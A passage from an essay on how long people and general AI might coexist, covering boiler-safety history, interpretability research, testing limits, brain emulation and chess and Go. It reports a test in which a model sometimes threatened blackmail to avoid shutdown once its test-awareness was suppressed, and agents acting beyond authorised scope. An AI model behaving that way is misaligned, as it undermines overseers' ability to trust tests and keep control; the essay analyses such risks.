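where $p$ is the pressure, $r$ the radius and $t$ the thickness of the wall. For a boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron and working at the limit of 110 pounds per square inch, this gives $110 \times 21 / 0.25 = 9{,}240$ pounds per square inch. Good iron plate could take about five times as much, which left a margin for weak seams and rust.

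None of these remedies needed thermodynamics, which explains how much work an engine can get from heat but not when its boiler will burst. Licences, inspections and tamper-proof valves needed only rules and people to enforce them, and the cold-water test needed a pump. Choosing a better water gauge took experiments. Only the pressure limit used any theory, and it needed just a simple formula from mechanics and measurements of iron's strength.

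One of the more scientific remedies, the Evans safety guard, did badly. It contained an alloy with a low melting point, which was supposed to warn the crew when the boiler got too hot. The Treasury Department introduced it under the 1852 law, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats it as a failure of "scientific technology".

It is hard to say how many lives the laws saved. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* finds that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 law did not. But steamboat travel had been getting safer per mile from the beginning, and the government's research may have helped more than its rules. The rules also failed when people ignored them. In April 1865 the *Sultana* set out on the Mississippi with several times its legal number of passengers and a hastily patched boiler. Its boilers exploded, and more than 1,100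 people died.

The 1852 law didn't cover factories. History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology* reports more than 1,200 boiler explosions in the United States between 1880 and 1890. Massachusetts wrote detailed rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a model code for the whole country by 1915, about a century after Americans began using high-pressure engines.

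Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, compared software to steam engines in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. She pointed out that boilers improved more slowly than the engines they supplied. AI has a similar imbalance, since companies almost certainly spend far more on making models capable than on explaining them.

### Reading the words inside a model

Researchers are starting to explain some of how these systems work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a way to read part of what happens inside Anthropic's Claude models before they answer.

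A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it has a long list of numbers, $h$, for every word in the text. The list from the last layer determines the scores for the next word, but the earlier lists mean nothing to a human reader. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the list at layer $\ell$ would change the final lists, both for the same word and for later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts, which removes whatever is peculiar to one sentence:

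$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Multiplying $h$, a list of numbers, by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that $h$ generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it came up in the middle layers. To test whether it affected the answer or was just a by-product, like the transistors that seemed to follow brightness, the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and left the other numbers unchanged. The answer changed to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the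 time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model finds the animal first and then the number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the "ant" pattern contains a little of the pattern for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The method captures only a small part of the model, as these word patterns never account for more than 10% of the variation in its internal numbers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the strongest patterns, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model processed a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued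 the passage in good Spanish, so its ability to keep writing Spanish did not depend on the pattern they had changed.

Gurnee and colleagues note that the method can also identify only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and that some of the words it finds make no sense to anyone. They don't claim that watching these patterns is enough to catch a dangerous model, because a harmful habit that training has made automatic might not appear in them. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda reports that he reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly published model. He expects the method to miss things and raise false alarms, and to be useful mainly for suggesting what to investigate.

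Lillicrap and Kording complained in 2019 that the available methods gave too little understanding to help anyone improve a network. Gurnee's team has since used its method for reading models to design a new kind of training, in which a model practises only what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its decisions. After this training, the model behaved dishonestly less often in tests where nobody interrupted it.

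### How far testing can replace explanation

Schoeman (2024), in *Epistemic Opacity*, argues that we struggle to understand neural networks for much the same reason that we struggle to understand brains, and that this difficulty may be a natural feature of complex systems, not a defect. People trust each other without understanding brains. A driving examiner, for example, watches someone drive for less than an hour and grants a licence for decades. But the examiner can rely on long experience of how human drivers behave after passing, and nobody has comparable experience with a newly released model.

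The cold-water test works because a boiler that holds 165 pounds per square inch will also hold 110. Requests to an AI system have no such order, and a model that solves a hard problem can still fail an easier one. Testers have to take a sample of tasks and hope that it is representative. If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. This is about 5% when

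$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. A company can run that many if a program checks the answers, but it could hardly do so if each test is a day's work that an expert has to judge.

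Even this calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an email assistant that learns that an executive is planning to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it processed the emails, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its perfect record on the test is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in use than it seemed. The result doesn't prove that the model would blackmail a real executive, because suppressing the patterns may have disturbed it in other ways too.

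Deliberate attacks are another problem for testers. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the Rahimi dispute, compares cryptography before it had a theory to alchemy. Code makers could judge a cipher by little except whether anyone had broken it. The Vigenère cipher was considered unbreakable for about three hundred years, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method for breaking it in 1863. A model that has resisted every known attack may likewise fail against a new one.

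So testing can replace explanation where mistakes do little harm and happen often enough to measure, as when a model drafts letters that someone will read before sending, but it is a poor substitute where one rare failure could be a disaster. In those cases, developers can still limit which accounts, tools and networks a system can use, much as the boiler law capped the pressure. They can do this without understanding how the system works internally, but the limits have to work, and in 2026 some AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. Limits also make a system less useful, so companies will be tempted to loosen them, much as steamboat crews hung extra weights on their safety valves to go faster.

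## How long would people and general AI live side by side?

How long people would have to keep such limits working depends on when general AI arrives and on what happens to people afterwards. The coexistence period would end once most people had moved into computers or greatly improved their minds, or once either people or general AI no longer existed. Its length is the gap between its start and the earliest of these endings:

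$$\text{length} = \min(T_{\text{emulated}},\ T_{\text{enhanced}},\ T_{\text{extinct}},\ T_{\text{banned}}) - T_{\text{general AI}}$$

Each $T$ is a year. Most forecasts are about the last $T$, but the other four matter just as much to a prediction of *long* coexistence.

### Easy machines and hard bodies

People and general AI might live side by side for a long time, partly because general AI may be physically much easier to build than the other things people hope the future will bring. Brains need little matter or energy, and AI engineers, unlike anyone copying a brain, can choose an easier design. Nerve cells work in ways that are easy for living cells, and many of their quirks may add nothing to how well the brain thinks, but an emulation might have to reproduce them anyway.

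Radical life extension and space settlement look hard for similar reasons. Bowhead whales can live for two centuries, and a clam nicknamed Ming reached 507 years, so long lives are possible. But these animals have genes for long life from conception. A treatment for adult humans would have to work on bodies that developed with different genes. Settling space would require moving huge amounts of material and keeping fragile bodies alive.

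If all this is right, generations of people could live beside machines smarter than they are without getting much longer lives, new planets or better minds. Someone who accepts the whole argument might put the chance of this above 50%, though that number is a judgement.

The part about space is weaker than it sounds, because energy alone doesn't rule out settlement. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about 9 kilowatt-hours, so a million tonnes would take as much energy as the world's power stations produce in about three hours. The real requirement would be higher, because rockets waste most of their fuel's energy and other planets are much further away. In any case, people who settled Mars or lived to 150 would still be people. Only emulation and mental enhancement could end the coexistence period by changing human minds.

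### Wilczek's ecology of intelligence

The physicist Frank Wilczek (2019), in *Ecology of Intelligence*, also expected a long coexistence, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thought machines would take "decades, if not centuries" to overtake people. Until then, autonomous machines, networks of machines and people increasingly linked to their devices would form an "ecology of intelligence".

Wilczek granted machines some large advantages. A transistor can switch 10 billion times a second, while a person stops noticing the separate pictures in a film at about 40 a second. (The ratio is 250 million, not the billion he gave.) Machines also correct their errors, can be fitted with new parts and don't die. But brains use all three dimensions, repair themselves and grow from cells that reproduce. He gave the most weight to the brain's connections, because a brain cell has thousands of them and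 a unit on a chip perhaps a hundred.

Chips are still mostly flat and can't repair or reproduce themselves. Their lack of connections has mattered much less. In GPT-3, which OpenAI described less than a year after Wilczek's talk, many units take input from 12,288 others. The chip doesn't need a wire for each connection, because it keeps the weights in memory and reuses the same circuits for one connection after another. This takes time and energy, but it gives a flat chip more connections per unit than he said brains have.

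He was mostly right about the hardware but wrong about how much it would limit machines. "Centuries" already looks far too long for mathematics, though "decades" could still be right for a system that can do every desk job. His claim that machines lack people's ability to learn by acting in the world has held up better. The robots that can't load a washing machine are evidence for it.

Wilczek welcomed a slow transition because he thought nobody could program morality into a machine, and that people and machines would have to work it out by dealing with each other. The coexistence he described comes mostly before machines overtake people, when people can still correct mistakes, whereas the physical argument is about the period afterward.

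### How much of the brain is on the map

A wiring map, or connectome, records which nerve cells connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough survey of this work. The table combines the report's figures with neuron and synapse counts from its online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

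| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most activity recorded at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | About 300 | All, in about ten worms; some 6,200 synapses each | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All; about 50 million synapses | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
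| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients |

According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the newest fly map covers the 166,700 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord and took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work. That is roughly half an hour per neuron.

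For the mouse map, researchers first recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons while the animal watched videos, then mapped the same piece of brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that the piece contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 neurons in it, which is lower than the cell count because many brain cells aren't neurons. In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

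### Why a wiring map is not a working brain

A map of a brain's wiring can be written as a large table in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign if they inhibit neuron $i$. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the map doesn't show how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or how easily each neuron fires.

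A modeller has to guess these values or measure them. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known fly model in 2024, and they guessed boldly. In a simple model of this kind, each neuron's voltage $v_i$ follows

$$\tau \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -v_i + g\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the recent firing of neuron $j$. The voltage leaks away at a rate set by $\tau$, and when it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and starts again. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same leak and the same threshold, and found the single constant $g$ by trial and error. A connection with 20 synapses therefore always counted exactly twice as much as one with 10.

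Even so, when they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in patterns that roughly matched recordings from real flies. This is impressive for such a crude model. But Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the test and that the model couldn't fly, court or learn. Flies may also be unusually easy to model. Mineault notes that wiring varies little from one fly brain to another and largely determines what the brain does, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning.

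Work on the worm suggests that a brain's wiring diagram may come decades before a working model. Researchers have had the worm's wiring since 1986, but models built from it long bore little resemblance to the activity measured in living worms. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports two preprints in which the wiring still helped to predict activity. According to the blog post *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a worm model from 2024 covers 136 of the 302 neurons, can only zigzag forward and doesn't learn. Schons replies that the worm is harder to study than its size suggests, since its head swings about so fast that microscopes can't follow all the cells. That explains the delay, but the missing data are still needed.

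Realistic behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. The start-up Eon Systems says it connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body and got several behaviours out of it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model came from Shiu's paper, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. Two weeks later, another team showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could steer a virtual fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a caution about deep learning. With enough training, the parts added around a brain model can produce the behaviour almost regardless of which animal's brain is modelled.

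Zanichelli and colleagues separate simulation, which only has to produce the right behaviour, from emulation, which has to produce it for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer well. If asked about a childhood holiday that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, while an emulation would remember the holiday or notice that it couldn't. Convincing imitations of particular people will probably come long before emulations. Some families may not care about the difference, though the people being imitated probably would.

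### What emulation might cost, and when

Schons, who led the work on the 2025 survey, expects a good emulation of a fly or a fish larva within three to eight years. His estimates for larger brains, which he calls optimistic, are about a billion dollars for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. Both estimates depend on emulating the small animals successfully first. He thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

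Schons is optimistic mainly because mapping is getting cheaper. In 2023 *Scaling connectomics*, a report for the charity Wellcome, put the cost of imaging a whole mouse brain at \$200–300 million and the cost of correcting the map at \$7–21 billion, and made a complete map a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Schons now sees a path to one in about five years for \$100 million. He credits a way of swelling brain tissue so that ordinary microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that give each cell its own colour, and a Google program called PATHFINDER that cuts human correction about 80-fold.

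The program alone wouldn't bring the cost down to \$100 million. Correcting one mouse neuron costs about \$1,000, or \$70 billion for the whole brain, and an 80-fold cut would still leave nearly \$900 million. The \$100 million figure also depends on the labels and the swelling working at full scale. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

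Recording living brains is harder. In the 1980s electrodes could take about 1,000 readings a second, from five cells at 200 readings each. Microscopes can now follow a million cells at about 20 readings a second each, or 20 million readings a second, a 20,000-fold gain in roughly 40 years. A whole mouse brain would need 14 billion readings a second and a human brain 17 trillion. At the same pace of improvement, recording would reach the rate needed for a mouse in about 26 years and for a human in about 55. It may never reach those rates, because the microscopes' light doesn't reach deep into a brain and electrodes damage it. Schons hopes that researchers can learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's activity from its shape and molecules, but he calls this speculative.

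Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But the team had to guess most of the wiring from a scan a million times too coarse to show it, and used far fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain has. The result showed that a computer can run a model of that size, but it didn't show that the model was anything like a person.

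The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. One of the Institute's researchers helped write the 2025 survey, so the two estimates are hardly independent. Shiu, who also co-wrote the survey, owns shares in Eon. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, a somewhat more independent source, gave emulation about a 50% chance by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

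A working human emulation in the 2040s wouldn't mean that people could move into computers. Schons expects the first one to combine data from many brains, without any one person's memories or personality. Copying an individual would come later, and he gives no date for it. Today's methods also require a dead brain, and many people would refuse to let someone slice theirs even if the copy were perfect. The first working emulation could therefore come decades before emulation changed most people's lives.

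*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. This seems right, because an emulation has to preserve somebody's mind. That requirement makes emulation hard, and it also prevents engineers from removing the slow parts.

Enhancement might arrive sooner because, like anaesthesia, it may not require a theory. But if parents could choose genes for intelligence in 2030, the first children to benefit would not be adults until around 2050, and they would live among billions of people without the change. A drug or implant for adults could spread faster, but none yet comes close to making an ordinary person as capable as a system that does research mathematics.

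### Could AI do the neuroscience?

All these dates assume that research proceeds at roughly a human pace. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thought human lifespans might double as a result. If AI sped up emulation research by as much, the slow progress so far would be due to the pace of human research, and the physical argument would have overstated how hard the problem is.

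Carl Shulman, who wrote with Bostrom about the evolution of intelligence, has suggested brain emulation as a project for early general AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so adding even a modest number of capable AI systems as researchers would transform the field. PATHFINDER is an early example of how AI can remove what looked like the main obstacle to emulation.

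Schons expects AI to help a great deal in some places but doubts that it will speed up the whole. Tissue takes time to prepare, experimenters learn much of their skill by hand, and the equipment is expensive. A simple formula shows why this matters. If a share $f$ of the work goes $k$ times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

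If general AI arrives in 2030, 18 years of work will remain before Schons's optimistic date for a human brain. If AI makes half of that work 100 times faster, the project will still take about nine more years. To get Amodei's tenfold speed-up, AI would have to accelerate at least 90% of the work, no matter how much faster it made that portion.

Amodei, one of the best-known optimists about AI and biology, knows about such bottlenecks but expects AI to reduce them by designing better experiments and running laboratory robots. He also wrote that, even with powerful AI, copying minds into computers would probably take longer than his 5-to-10-year window. So he agrees that emulation would lag behind general AI, although he disagrees about how much else would change in the meantime.

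### When AI does the AI research

AI research may move faster than brain research because it requires less laboratory work, such as preparing tissue. If AI systems could build better successors, which then built still better ones, the gap between machines and people might grow from small to enormous within a few years. Coexistence might technically continue, but people, with the same brains as before, might have no more say in events than chimpanzees have in how a nature reserve is run.

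In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Even if Claude's share had taken no time, the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. If Claude's share were 90%, the speed-up would be 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times. Most of the acceleration comes when people have almost no tasks left that delay the rest.

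Other evidence suggests those last tasks will be hard to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The study included only two case studies and used a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Still, judging what would count as a convincing answer is a different skill from writing code.

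Overall AI ability isn't clearly accelerating yet either. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024. The difference is too small to show that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But AI may already be helping substantially with problems that keep getting harder, so the small difference doesn't rule out a later acceleration.

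### Does a slow path lead somewhere safer?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades even if its methods improve quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and the spread of those products through the economy. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, because owners first had to rebuild their buildings and reorganise the work around them. Hospitals, courts and banks also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there are serious.

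This argument is convincing for hospitals but less so for AI companies, which can put a new model to work on their own research the same day, without a regulator's permission. If the important change happens inside a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere will give people less time than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore depends on AI research itself needing a lot of slow contact with the outside world.

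Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think slow AI progress wouldn't save humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems by training and can't choose precisely what goals those systems end up with, so a system much more capable than people would pursue goals that don't include keeping people alive. Their argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability. They think the outcome of building superintelligence is easier to predict than the speed or route, just as one can predict that ice in hot water will melt without tracking each molecule.

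The disagreement is about whether mistakes with weak systems teach people how to handle strong ones. If they do, a slow path lets people learn from accidents, as engineers learned from burst boilers. Yudkowsky and Soares think the important test comes only when a system could defeat us, and that nobody gets a second try. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail test gives this view some support, since a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it. But their position also requires that decades of work would fail to solve the problem, just as a few rushed years would, and their argument for that is much weaker than their argument that nobody has solved it yet. A slow path seems clearly better than a fast one, even if it isn't safe.

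### Choosing not to build it

People might also decide against building general AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants developers to avoid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Under his proposal, developers could build a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but not an agent that could replace most office workers.

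He would enforce this partly with limits on computing, including a cap of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about half that many. A fixed cap would weaken as algorithms improved. If better algorithms triple what developers get from each operation every year, $10^{27}$ operations would achieve about 240 times as much after five years, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. They would also have to agree on it, and a country that cheated could gain a great deal.

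Amodei made a milder proposal in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and CBS News quoted President Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

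Outside evaluators delay AI development only if someone acts on what they find. But companies have shown that they can pause when alarmed enough. OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned run. Those delays lasted weeks and hardly affect the length of a coexistence measured in decades.

If human emulation would end the coexistence period, delaying general AI would shorten that period by making it start later. If governments held back general AI until 2050 while brain science continued, emulation might come first, and people would meet general AI with better knowledge of their own minds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds most of the value of investing in emulation in a similar scenario, where a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature, but considers such a moratorium unlikely. Someone who wants people to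 have more time to prepare should care about the years before general AI as well as the years after it.

The table below uses 2030 as an early date for general AI, from the corrected version of Cotra's forecast, and 2050 as a late date, from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. It uses 2048 for Schons's "late 2040s". Except where noted, it also treats the period of coexistence as ending as soon as emulation works, which is a generous assumption.

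| General AI arrives | What else happens | Length of coexistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | Human emulation in 2048 | 18 years |
| 2030 | Emulation 20 to 50 years later than that | 38 to 68 years |
| 2030 | AI does half the remaining emulation work 100 times faster | About 9 years |
| 2030 | AI makes all the remaining work ten times faster | About 2 years |
| 2030 | Few people choose emulation, and enhancement stays modest | Possibly centuries |
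| 2023, on the loosest definition | Emulation between 2068 and 2098 | 45 to 75 years |
| 2050 | Human emulation in 2048 | None |
| Any year | AI spreads slowly and people keep control, but no one learns to emulate or greatly enhance minds | No natural end |
| Any year | Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and someone builds superintelligence | Unknown, ending in extinction |
| Never | Limits like Aguirre's hold | None |

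## What has happened where people already live with a better machine?

Chess players have lived with machines that play better than they do for nearly thirty years, and Go players for about ten, and both groups are still playing. American farm horses and English hand-loom weavers also lasted for decades after the machines that replaced them first appeared, but they did much worse.

### Chess after Deep Blue

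In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match in which both men could consult a chess program, or engine. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. Engines rarely miss a tactic, so they removed much of Kasparov's usual advantage.

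A person playing chess with an engine's help became known as a centaur. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person in a centaur usually added little chess judgement and mostly decided which program to follow when their advice conflicted.

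By then people could hardly compete alone. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* dates the end of any meaningful contest between the best human and an engine to 2005. The gap has kept growing, and chess ratings give a rough idea of its size. A player's expected share of the points is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{engine}}-R_{\text{player}})/400}}$$

where each $R$ is a rating. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had, and leading engines now have ratings of around 3,600. The formula gives Carlsen at his peak fewer than two points from 100 games. (Engines earn their ratings against other engines, so the two scales may not match exactly.)

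A chess player much weaker than an engine can seldom improve on its move, but he might still choose well between two engines. According to Marginal Revolution, even this stopped making sense years ago because engines had become so strong. Choosing became useful again when engines of very different designs appeared, but by then a program was making the choice. There is no agreed date for the end of the centaurs' advantage. It had probably gone from ordinary games by the mid-2010s, which would mean it lasted 10 to 15 years.

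People may have kept improving on engines' play for longer in correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. The forum post *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* suggests, with low confidence, that people help by telling the engine which openings to analyse deeply. The results can't settle this, because an engine can now defend almost any sound position. In the world championship final that Jon Edwards won in 2022, nearly every game was a draw, and one of his opponents gave him a knight for nothing. If both sides can always draw, a better partnership between person and engine will have almost no effect on the results. Most other work has no such limit, so a person's contribution might remain visible for longer.

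### Players, audiences and cheats

Chess has done well. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and a popular television drama. Young players train against engines from the start, and in 2021 Abhimanyu Mishra became a grandmaster at 12 years and 4 months, a record at the time. Spectators have also benefited, because an engine's live evaluation shows beginners when a grandmaster has made a mistake.

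Chess engines have also had drawbacks. Goodwin (2022), a student who uses engines to prepare, complained that computers had made the best players' games boring and predictable. The complaint was about the 2018 world championship, in which all twelve games at the normal speed were draws. Some leading players have turned to a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless.

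Cheating is the more serious problem, because a phone now plays better than the world champion. In 2019 a photograph showed the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and the international federation banned him for six years. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, and later said he believed Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board, and the federation's investigators found no evidence that he cheated in that game. Players now have to prove that their moves are their own, and even an honest player may not be able to remove all suspicion.

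### Go players learned from the programs

The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined what happened to professional play afterwards. They took more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021 and used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move cost the player:

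$$\text{quality}=100-(\text{chance of winning after the program's move}-\text{chance after the player's move})$$

If the program's choice would leave a 52% chance of winning and the player's choice leaves 49%, the move scores 97.

Scientific American reports that the average quality of human Go players' moves stayed about level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues put the rise at 0.60 points a move, with a further 0.52 for novel moves, which nobody had played before in that position. Before AlphaGo, such moves were on average worse than familiar ones.

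A gain of 0.60 percentage points is small for one move, but over 50 moves it adds up to about 30 percentage points in the chance of winning if the opponent hasn't improved too. The comparison has no control group, since every professional could study the new programs. But players had made no progress for more than six decades, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had improved in just those years for some other reason. Some of the gain could come from memorising the programs' openings. The team tested for this and concludes that the programs may also have encouraged players to explore beyond traditional strategies.

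Lee himself retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player again, there was an opponent he could not defeat. He also had a long-running dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Other players adapted, including Shin Jin-seo, who became the world's top player. His nickname puns on the Korean for "artificial intelligence" because his moves so often match a program's.

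### When does a person improve the machine's answer?

Chess suggests that a partnership works only while the person has something to add, and experiments in other fields mostly agree. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare such different tasks, the team used a standardised difference:

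$$g\approx\frac{\text{average with people and AI together}-\text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

People with AI did much better than people working alone ($g$ = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beat about 74% of people without it. But the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.23, 95% range −0.39 to −0.07).

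The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a $g$ of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, with a $g$ of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same program design and the same kind of volunteers for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
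| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% on reviews. Someone who always knew which to believe could therefore have gained a lot on both tasks. The volunteers came close to this on birds, but on reviews they did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the AI. This is probably because people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when the machine is wrong.

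Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average. The type of task did matter. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options, and seemed to gain when people created something, such as text or images. However, only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and the gain could be due to chance.

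In over 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three of the experiments divided the work between the AI and the person in advance, with encouraging but inconclusive results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes better evidence from a large Swedish trial of breast screening. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44% less reading to do because the AI helped to decide which scans needed two readers.

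Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was a single trial on written cases, and with real patients the relevant facts have to be gathered first. Still, it suggests that doctors can have a better answer in front of them and not use it.

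The experiments that Vaccaro's team collected predate today's AI systems. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks, giving a person the final say tends to lower average accuracy. The person may still be worth keeping to prevent rare disasters, which barely affect average accuracy.

### Do people lose skills when a machine helps?

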